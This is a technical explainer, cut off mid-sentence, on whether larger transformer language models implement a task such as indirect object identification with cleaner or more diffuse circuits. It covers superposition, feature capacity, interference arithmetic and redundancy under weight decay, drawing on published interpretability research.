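# Whether larger models have cleaner or more diffuse circuits for the same task

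## What it means for a circuit to be clean or diffuse, and what counts as extra capacity

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task. Researchers have mapped circuits mostly in language models orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, and how the circuit for a given task changes as the network grows is an open question. The circuit may get cleaner, because a small network has so few parts that each serves several purposes, while a larger network has room for parts that serve only this task. Or it may get more diffuse, because ordinary training does not reward using fewer parts, so the extra parts each end up doing a small share of the same work.

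The best-studied example is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit) and the test sentences vary only in controlled ways.

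### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The length of this list is the network's width, and each number is one dimension. Layers update the stream one after another, and each contains a set of attention heads and a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at a single position and, in the simplest design, passes the result on only if it is above zero.

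Heads and MLP blocks add their results to the stream and do not overwrite what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything added since:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers draw this as a graph in which the nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins one node's output to a later node's input.

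The stream carries features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this name has occurred before". Many researchers picture a feature as a direction in the space of the stream's numbers, which Barez and colleagues call a useful approximation with known exceptions. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, though this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove that the network had too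 few neurons to give each feature its own.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

To learn which parts of a network a task depends on, researchers ablate them: they replace a part's activity with something uninformative and measure how the network's performance changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average activity of earlier ones. They instead used the part's average activity over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who appears twice. Another option is to use activity from a nearly identical input with a different right answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right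 answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's task behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour in GPT-2 small as a logit difference, the raw score the model gives "Mary" minus the raw score it gives "John". The full model averaged 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of that, which is 87% faithfulness. The heads fall into seven roles. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The heads also rely on the MLP blocks, which were left running throughout the experiments. GPT-2 small cannot do the task when every MLP block except the first is removed.

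A circuit can include most of the expected components and still fail to reproduce the model's performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found circuit for the same task that contains at least 90% of the nodes Wang and colleagues identified by hand but has a faithfulness of 0%.

### Four meanings of "clean"

People who call a circuit clean may mean that it has few parts, that it takes up a small fraction of the model, that each part has one role a person can name, or that other tasks make little use of the same parts. As models grow, a circuit can become cleaner in one of these senses and more diffuse in another.

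Suppose a small model has 10,000 edges and uses 300 of them in its circuit for the John-and-Mary task, while a larger model has 300,000 edges and uses 1,500. Circuit size, the number of parts or connections in the circuit, is five times greater in the larger model. But circuit fraction, that number divided by all the parts or connections in the model, falls from 3% to 0.5%. The larger model could therefore be cited as evidence that circuits become more diffuse with scale or that they become cleaner.

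Of the two figures, the fraction is easier to misread. If the larger model had used the same 300 edges, its fraction would have dropped to 0.1% with no change in the mechanism. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Doubling the nodes therefore gives about four times as many edges, and a circuit whose edge count doubles will make up half as large a fraction of the model. The paper's method found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, with 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges, or around 1,500. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) found a circuit of 68 edges among GPT-2 small's 32,000, about 0.2%, for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with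 a later year. The tasks and search methods differ, so this comparison is no evidence about how circuits grow with model size. But the CodeLlama circuit would take more work to read, despite its smaller percentage.

The fraction of a model that a single circuit uses depends on the unit counted. The indirect-object circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give 1.1%, because they count each head separately at each token position.

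Redundancy can make a count of a circuit's parts misleading. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little copying took over. If a network ran two complete, identical mechanisms in parallel, either would be faithful alone, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit would return only one of them, half the true size. Such searches are standard (Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of the model's performance), and they will tend to understate diffuseness that comes from duplication. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same parts are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed parts at random or role by role, but failed when they searched for the most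 damaging removals, with gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original score.

It is harder to measure whether each part has only one role, though tests exist for particular roles. All three name movers reproduce the name they attend to in more than 95% of trials, compared with under 20% for an average head. The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues examined were less uniform. Four resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the subject's name, which is the wrong answer.

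A part can also have a clear role in one task and a different one elsewhere. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, they raise the score of "B". In the indirect-object circuit, their output mainly indicates where the repeated name first appeared. Circuits for different tasks can also overlap heavily. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Merullo and colleagues that in GPT-2 medium, the circuits for indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads.

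In the invented case, suppose the 300 edges in the small model's circuit also served a dozen other tasks, while the 1,500 in the larger model's circuit served only this one. The larger circuit would take longer to read but would be easier to remove without damaging anything else. Whether it counts as cleaner depends on whether the goal is to read the circuit or to remove it.

### Which kind of capacity

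"Larger" usually means more parameters, the numbers set by training. A model can gain parameters through wider layers (more dimensions in the residual stream and more neurons per block), more attention heads, or more layers. Extra width gives features more room for separate directions, which reduces interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from its direction overlapping with another's. Extra heads add separate routes for moving information between tokens, and these may be dedicated to a task or duplicate one another. Extra layers allow more steps in sequence. There is no reason to expect all of these changes to affect a circuit in the same way.

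Real families of models mix them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, so that researchers could study the effect of size. The five smallest look like this, with edge counts from Bayat Makou and colleagues:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Edges in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
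| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 |

The 1-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter model but has eight fewer layers and half as many heads in each layer, so its graph has one eighth as many edges. A circuit with the same number of edges in both models would be an eight times larger fraction of the graph in the bigger one, purely because of the architecture.

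The edge counts follow from a short formula. Each Pythia layer has $H$ heads and one MLP block, which run side by side and cannot read each other's output, so a layer has $n = H + 1$ nodes. With $L$ layers, every node can read from every node in the layers before it. Each node also reads the input and feeds the final output, and one more edge runs straight from input to output:

$$E = n^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + 2nL + 1$$

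For Pythia-1B, with $n = 9$ and $L = 16$, this gives 9,720 + 288 + 1 = 10,009. Width does not appear in the formula, so the 410M and 1.4B models have identical graphs, although the larger has four times the parameters, excluding the tables that encode and decode tokens. Because neurons sit inside the nodes, a count of edges between blocks would not change if a task that once depended on 50 neurons in an MLP block came to depend on 500. Only a count of neurons or features would show the change.

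Of these five models, the 410M and 1.4B come closest to differing only in width. However, the dimension of each head, which is the width divided by the number of heads, also doubles from 64 to 128.

Circuit size also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but Conmy and colleagues count roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 11,467 for Pythia-160M, mostly because they treat the three inputs of each head as separate nodes. Circuit sizes from two papers are comparable only if both papers divide the model in the same way.

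### Equal task, equal performance

If the larger model also does the task better, its extra parts may account for the extra accuracy, and the comparison no longer shows how models of different sizes distribute the same job. This problem arises in practice with small models. On a task of copying a word from an earlier sequence, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia-70M was right in 30% to 67% of cases, depending on how common the words were, while the four larger models were right in at least 92.9%. Tigges and colleagues left the 70M model out of their analysis of the indirect-object algorithm because it does not learn the task.

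Comparing models on a fixed task also requires a fixed measure of success. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences and gives the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap presumably comes from the choice of sentences and of what counts as a success, and a comparison between models that mixed such measures would be meaningless.

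The same faithfulness percentage can also set a more demanding target for a more confident model, since keeping 80% of a logit difference of 3 means keeping 2.4, while keeping 80% of a logit difference of 5 means keeping 4. Circuit size also depends on search settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving their pruning threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three for the same model and task. A twofold difference in circuit size between a small model and a large one is within that range.

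Tigges and colleagues dealt with unequal performance by choosing tasks simple enough that nearly all their models ended up equally good at them, so their results cover only easy tasks. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models cannot do and which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

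## The argument that larger models can give a task its own mechanism

Larger models may have cleaner circuits because their features are less crowded. In a small network, overlapping features make parts serve several purposes, and the network may also need some parts only to correct the resulting errors. A wider network could do the same task without those corrective parts.

Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity interpretability team, held a version of this view in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes it as a curve of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the room to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More powerful models have crisper concepts, and Olah expected this to continue until about human-level performance,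 after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. The post is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views" in a comment.

Hubinger's post makes a claim about concepts, not about how many parts a network uses for a fixed task. It compares better models with worse ones, so it does not hold performance equal. Its example is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, both image classifiers. InceptionV1 has about 7 million parameters and AlexNet about 60 million, so the example links interpretability to quality and depth, and if anything is evidence against a link to parameter count. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, found the evidence weak because nobody had a mechanistic account of how the classifiers build these concepts. He added that people may be unable to recover a network's concepts from its weights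 even if they would understand those concepts, much as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. Barez and colleagues are less hopeful about scale in general, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen as models grow.

Olah's explanation for the messy middle of the curve, that the models lack room, is the part that researchers have since turned into mathematics.

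### A toy model of crowding

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with Olah among them, built a network simple enough that they knew in advance what every feature was. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct them:

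$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The bias $b$ shifts each output up or down by a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, so mistakes on important features cost more. In a language model, the counterpart of importance is how much knowing the feature improves the prediction of the next token.

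Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term is the loss from leaving a feature out, and the second is the loss from interference. In this linear version, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss, so training keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With a ReLU, a slightly negative bias can push small false readings below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. Interference then adds little loss unless several overlapping features are active together, which seldom happens if each feature is rare.

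A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance represents more of the features as they become sparser. When the features are always active, it represents only the two most important, with one dimension each. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In a version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions first as sparsity increases, and the most important ones start last, at high sparsity.

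How much space a network gives a feature depends on how often the feature occurs as well as how important it is. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them occurred. When it occurred more often, the other four moved away and left it more space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it.

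These networks only store and recover features, but a circuit also has to compute with them. In another experiment, the group trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At moderate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly served one feature each, and a few other neurons each served many unimportant ones. Crowding can also add parts to a circuit. In one recurring arrangement, a neuron handles two features, and one of them leaks strongly into the output for the other. A second neuron then suppresses the affected output whenever the leak would occur. A network with neurons to spare could give each feature its own neuron and would not need the suppressing one.

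Elhage and colleagues think of the input $x$ as the activity of an imagined, much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. They suggest that the networks people train are noisy, compressed versions of such larger, sparser networks. If so, a small network's circuit for a task is a noisy, compressed version of a cleaner one, and its circuits should become cleaner as the network grows towards the imagined one. This expectation is part of one of the group's working definitions of a feature, which is any property that a sufficiently large network will reliably give its own neuron. They admit that the definition is slightly circular, and it cannot serve as evidence that large networks have such neurons.

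### How a network divides its dimensions among features

The toy experiments show some features getting a whole dimension and others a fraction of one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define that fraction as the feature's capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes feature $i$ itself, so a feature whose direction overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Two equally long features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. With 10,000 features along random directions in 768 dimensions, each would have about 0.07. The capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most $D$, the number of dimensions, so once the total reaches $D$, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

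Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing this fixed budget among features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if it got slightly more capacity. If one partly represented feature had a higher marginal benefit than another, moving some capacity to it would lower the loss, so at the best division all partly represented features have the same marginal benefit, $\lambda$. A feature whose marginal benefit stays above $\lambda$ even at full capacity gets a dimension to itself, and one whose marginal benefit is below $\lambda$ even at zero capacity gets nothing. Features share dimensions only if each increase in capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. In their models, this holds for sparse features, but for dense ones the returns increase, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

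They solved one case exactly. The network has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using neurons that square their inputs and fewer neurons than there are features. For very sparse features, their solution comes close to a simple rule:

$$C_i \approx \min\left(1, \frac{v_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

A feature's capacity is proportional to its importance until the feature has a full dimension to itself. When the network gets wider and the set of features stays the same, $\lambda$ falls, and more features get their own dimension, in order of importance. This is the most precise form of the argument that a larger network can dedicate capacity to a task.

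However, a feature with full capacity may not correspond to a single neuron. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a feature can have its own dimension and still be spread across several neurons. Each of those neurons would then respond to several features, even though the features do not overlap. The capacity of a task's features also does not determine how many heads or neurons the network uses to compute with them.

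### What extra width does to interference

Simple arithmetic shows how much cleaner a reading could get. Suppose that part of a network detects the feature "this name has occurred before" by measuring how far the residual stream points along that feature's direction, a vector $w$ of length 1. The feature is active with strength 1. So are $k$ others, each along its own random direction $w_j$, also of length 1. The reading is

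$$w\cdot\Big(w + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\Big) = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w\cdot w_j$$

The correct answer is 1 and the rest is noise. For random directions, each overlap $w\cdot w_j$ is zero on average. Its square averages $1/m$, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the noise is about $k/m$.

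With 20 other features active, the variance is 0.026 at a width of 768, the width of Pythia-160M, and 0.005 at a width of 4,096. The typical error falls from 0.16 to 0.07. Suppose the network treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the name has occurred before, and the errors follow a bell curve. The narrower network would raise a false alarm on about one in a thousand of the tokens where the feature is absent, and the wider one practically never. A network with clean readings can do without the extra parts that would help a network with frequent false alarms check or correct the signal.

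Assuming random directions probably overstates the noise in the small network, though. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent twenty features in ten dimensions. The features came in two groups of ten, and those in the same group always occurred together. The network gave the features within each group nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps fell between groups, where they did little harm. The features that one task uses also tend to occur together, so even a narrow network may keep their directions nearly perpendicular. Extra width would then mainly reduce interference from other features active at the same time, such as those for the text's topic or language.

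### From "can" to "will"

A wider network can give a task its own mechanism, but whether it does depends on what it learns to represent in the extra dimensions. Elhage and colleagues ran a version of their toy model with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of dimensions per learned feature did not change. They expect the same result whenever there are far more features worth learning than dimensions to hold them.

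Language probably has enough useful features to fill a larger model's extra dimensions. Language models have learned facts about some people whom, Elhage and colleagues guess, the training text mentions less than once in a million tokens. There are very many such facts to learn. A network that kept its extra dimensions free for the features it already had would have a higher loss than one that used them to learn new features. Ordinary training rewards only lower loss, so nothing in it keeps those dimensions free.

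If the network with 4,096 dimensions represents 5.3 times as many features as the one with 768, and the new features are active as often as the old ones, then about 107 other features are active at once instead of 20. The variance of the noise is then 107/4,096, or about 0.026, the same as in the smaller network.

But the new features may well be rarer than the old ones, since a network that can hold only some features should hold the most useful first. Suppose a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, so that the hundredth most common feature occurs a hundredth as often as the most common. If the network goes from 10,000 features to about 53,000, the average number of other features active at once rises only from 20 to about 23, so nearly all the gain from extra width remains.

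| Width | Other features active | Variance of the noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 20 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 20 (no new features) | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 23 (new features are rarer) | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 107 (new features are as common) | 0.026 | 0.16 |

The important question is therefore how the number of simultaneously active features grows with width, and there is little direct evidence on this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives a count for one production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The count comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the middle layer, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, whether the dictionary had 1 million, 4 million or 34 million entries. If the true number is anywhere near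 300, the 20 in the example is too low, and the noise in real models is higher than the table suggests at every width. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries before a feature for them appeared. These results fit the idea that additional features are mostly rare, but the support is weak, because the training penalty on active features influences the count, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and Anthropic has not published the model's width. The results also come from enlarging the dictionary for one model, which is different from enlarging the model.

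### Why a common task might gain when the average neuron does not

Scherlis and colleagues' rule can be used to work out which features benefit if the number of features grows with width. They worked out a case in which one feature is more important than the rest and all the others are equal. For very sparse features, the special one gets a dimension of its own once it is about $(N-1)/(D-1)$ times as important as the others, where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features, that is 13 times as important at a width of 768 and 2.4 times at 4,096. A feature five times as important as the others would get 38% of a dimension at the smaller width and a whole one at the larger. If the number of features also grew 5.3-fold, and the added features were as important as the old ones, the threshold at the larger width would still be 13 and the feature would still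 get 38%.

The result changes if the features a larger model adds are less important than the existing ones. Suppose importance is inversely proportional to rank, and a network of width 768 divides its dimensions among 100,000 features. By the rule above, the top 97 or so get a dimension each, and the feature ranked 300th gets about a third of one. If the width grows to 4,096 and the number of features grows in the same proportion, to 533,000, with all the new ones ranked below the old, about 516 features get a dimension each, including the one ranked 300th.

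In both networks, 12.6% of the dimensions belong to a single feature, and the average number of features per dimension is 130. Randomly sampling neurons and counting how many serve one feature would therefore show no difference between the two. Yet the features of a common task, if they rank 300th in both networks, share dimensions in the smaller network and have their own in the larger one. Probing neurons in real models of different sizes therefore cannot settle what happens to the circuit of one task, and studying that circuit cannot settle what happens to neurons overall.

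Only features ranked between the old cut-off and the new one gain. Those in the top 97 already had full capacity, and the feature ranked 50,000th is no worse off but still has only about 1% of a dimension. Completing the John-and-Mary sentence depends on features that occur throughout stories and news reports, so it is a good candidate for a gain, unlike recalling a fact about an obscure village. The calculation also assumes that a feature's importance determines whether it gets its own dimension. In the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues, very high sparsity put even the most important features into shared directions, so the most important features get their own dimensions only in some toy models.

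### How overlap changes with width in real language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connected these toy models to measurements to study why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. They trained a slightly modified version of the toy network with up to 10,240 features of varying frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. Positive weight decay made the network represent only about as many features as it had dimensions, while negative weight decay, which pushed every feature's direction towards length 1, made it represent all of them with overlaps.

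In the first regime, the loss comes from features the network leaves out. Extra width lets it represent more of those features, but the ones it already represented get no cleaner because they had little interference. In the second regime, the network already represents every feature, so extra width can only reduce the overlap between them.

Their explanation of the second regime starts from the error when a single feature $j$ is active. The output for some other feature $i$ receives a false signal of about $W_i\cdot W_j$, which adds the square of that overlap to the loss. Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

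$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

When $\nu$ is much larger than $m$, this is close to $\sqrt{1/m}$, so the squared overlap is about $1/m$ and the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the noise estimate of $k/m$ does not assume that training placed the features badly.

Once the features far outnumber the dimensions, adding more features barely changes $\kappa$. Interference rises when more of them are active at once, and the loss in the toy networks rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features. There is a limit, because only about $m^2/2$ directions can come close to the ideal arrangement. In the trained toy networks, the most frequent features came close to it, with squared overlaps that matched $\kappa^2$, while the rarer ones had larger overlaps. If frequencies fall off steeply enough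 with rank, the rare features account for most of the loss, which is then no longer proportional to $1/m$.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured overlaps between rows of the language model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. After they scaled all the rows to the same length, the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

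This is good evidence that overlap between a fixed set of directions shrinks with width in ordinary language models, but much weaker evidence for cleaner circuits. The vocabulary does not grow with the network's width, so the head is the one place where the number of features stays fixed, and the measurement cannot show whether the number of features inside the network grows with width. The fall in loss is a hint that the number of active features does not keep pace with width, because in the toy model a proportional rise would cancel the improvement. But other theories also explain falling loss, some by supposing that larger models learn more skills. All the models that Liu and colleagues measured, including the largest, were still in superposition. These results suggest that features in a wider network interfere less with each other, but that few if any are free of interference.

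### Larger models are not only wider

The noise falls as $1/m$, but the width $m$ grows slowly with parameter count. Liu and colleagues infer from DeepMind's Chinchilla models that parameter count rises as about the 2.52nd power of width. A model with ten times the parameters is then only about 2.5 times as wide, and going from 768 to 4,096 dimensions takes about 70 times the parameters.

Making the best use of extra parameters may mean adding even less width. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, at twelve sizes between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters. The shape with the lowest loss had 6 layers at the smallest size and 40 at the largest. In their fit, the best depth grows as the 0.46th power of parameter count and the best width as about the 0.27th power, so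 a model with ten times the parameters has 2.9 times the layers but only 1.9 times the width. With that increase in width, the variance of the noise would fall by slightly less than half if the number of active features stayed constant.

Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition, which combines how strongly a network's outputs respond to small input changes with how much the responses to different parts of the input overlap. Among models of the same size with at least 10 million parameters, network shapes with lower loss also had less gradient superposition, with correlations of 0.95 or more. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. The measure describes the network's behaviour from input to output and does not count features, so it cannot show whether any one task got its own mechanism. Sun and colleagues also decline to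 draw rules for large-scale training from models this small.

Liu and colleagues observe a similar shift at the other end of the range, where the growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to have come mainly from added layers. The interference argument is about width, so it gives little reason to expect that added depth will produce a cleaner circuit for a task the model could already do.

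## The argument that larger models spread a task over many parts

A feature can have its own dimension and still affect the output through fifty neurons. Ordinary training minimizes next-token prediction error plus, usually, a small penalty on large weights, and neither term depends directly on how many neurons or heads a task uses. The number of parts in a larger model's circuit therefore depends on whether extra parts lower the loss, which they can do in several ways.

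### Extra copies reduce noise

Suppose a neuron delivers the signal "this name has occurred before" with a random error of variance $s^2$. If $k$ neurons deliver the same signal with independent errors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and the next layer averages them, the variance of the error becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\Big) = \frac{1}{k^2}\cdot k s^2 = \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Averaging four copies of a neuron halves the typical error if their errors are independent. A network with idle neurons can therefore lower its loss by using them as copies. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports groups of such near-copies in the last layers of wide image classifiers.

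Averaging copies removes errors only if the errors are independent, and errors from interference mostly are not, because neurons that read the same direction all pick up the same overlaps with other features. If each copy's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ copies has variance $s^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/k\right)$, which never falls below $\rho s^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies leave 55% of the original variance and a hundred copies leave 50.5%. Copies help more with errors specific to each neuron, such as traces of its random starting weights. They also help against dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions as a possible cause of redundant representations. If each neuron is off 10% of the time, a signal carried by one neuron is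 lost 10% of the time and a signal carried by three is lost 0.1% of the time.

The gain from each further copy shrinks quickly. The second copy removes half of $s^2$, and the tenth removes about 1%. At some point a neuron does more good serving another feature. Take a layer of $n$ neurons that each serve one feature, where feature $i$ has importance $v_i$ and $k_i$ copies, so that noise adds $\sum_i v_i s^2/k_i$ to the loss. The division of neurons with the lowest loss is

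$$k_i = n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{v_j}}$$

With a fixed set of features, doubling the neurons doubles the copies of every feature. If the number of features grows too, the result depends on how important the new ones are. Suppose importance is inversely proportional to rank, and the layer grows from 20,000 neurons and 10,000 features to 80,000 neurons and 40,000 features. The feature ranked 100th then goes from about 10 copies to about 20, although the average number of neurons per feature stays at two.

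In the argument for cleaner circuits, an old feature could also gain its own dimension when the new features were less important. A common task can therefore have both a cleaner signal and more neurons carrying it under the same condition. However, the calculation assumes at least one neuron per feature, which language models probably do not have.

### What weight decay costs

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it might seem to discourage the use of many neurons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, set out what it does to a single ReLU neuron. If the neuron has input weight $w$ and output weight $v$, its contribution per unit of positive input is $p = vw$, with $w$ positive. Doubling $w$ and halving $v$ leaves the contribution unchanged but changes the penalty, which is lowest when the two weights are equally large:

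$$\min_{vw = p}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(w^2 + v^2) = |p|$$

If $k$ copies of a neuron each contribute $p/k$, their minimum total weight penalty is $k \cdot |p|/k = |p|$, the same as for one neuron that contributes $p$. For a contribution of 4, a neuron with weights 1 and 4 has a penalty of 8.5, a neuron with weights 2 and 2 has a penalty of 4, and four neurons whose weights are all 1 also have a total penalty of 4. Weight decay therefore favours neither one neuron nor many, so any benefit from averaging favours many.

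With several inputs and outputs, the weight decay penalty on a neuron is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. The total penalty is therefore higher when copies read different directions. If two neurons read directions 30 degrees to either side of the one needed, their penalty is 15% higher than if both read it exactly, as long as both are active. Weight decay thus pushes copies to read the same direction without reducing their number.

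*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) nevertheless describes weight decay as leading to solutions in which many neurons have zero weights. This is compatible with the tie, because a penalty proportional to $|p|$ removes neurons that reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty, and some of the remaining networks with equal penalties use few neurons. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds these sparse networks, so they designed a training method that sets weak neurons to exactly zero.

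The tie also has a limit when a signal passes through several layers. A chain of two neurons has three weights, and the smallest weight-decay penalty at which it can contribute $p$ is $\tfrac{3}{2}|p|^{2/3}$. Splitting that contribution equally among $k$ separate chains multiplies the penalty by $k^{1/3}$, so eight chains incur twice the penalty of one. But if every copy in one layer connects to every copy in the next, the penalty falls back to that of a single chain. With eight copies in each layer, one connection between neurons becomes 64. Weight decay therefore favors a single chain over separate chains, but not over dense bundles of copies, which look especially diffuse in a count of connections.

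With a fixed penalty of $\mu$ per nonzero weight, by contrast, the best number of copies does not depend on the size of the network. Each copy needs at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, so $k$ copies add $2\mu k$ to the loss. The sum of this penalty and the averaging loss $s^2/k$ is smallest at $k = s/\sqrt{2\mu}$, or at a single neuron if that value is below one. Weight-sparse models limit connections in this way, because researchers train them with most weights held at exactly zero.

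### When many neurons can be read as one

Copies do not have to make a circuit hard to read. Suppose $k$ neurons read the same direction $w$ with different positive strengths $c_i$ and have output weights $v_i$. Then

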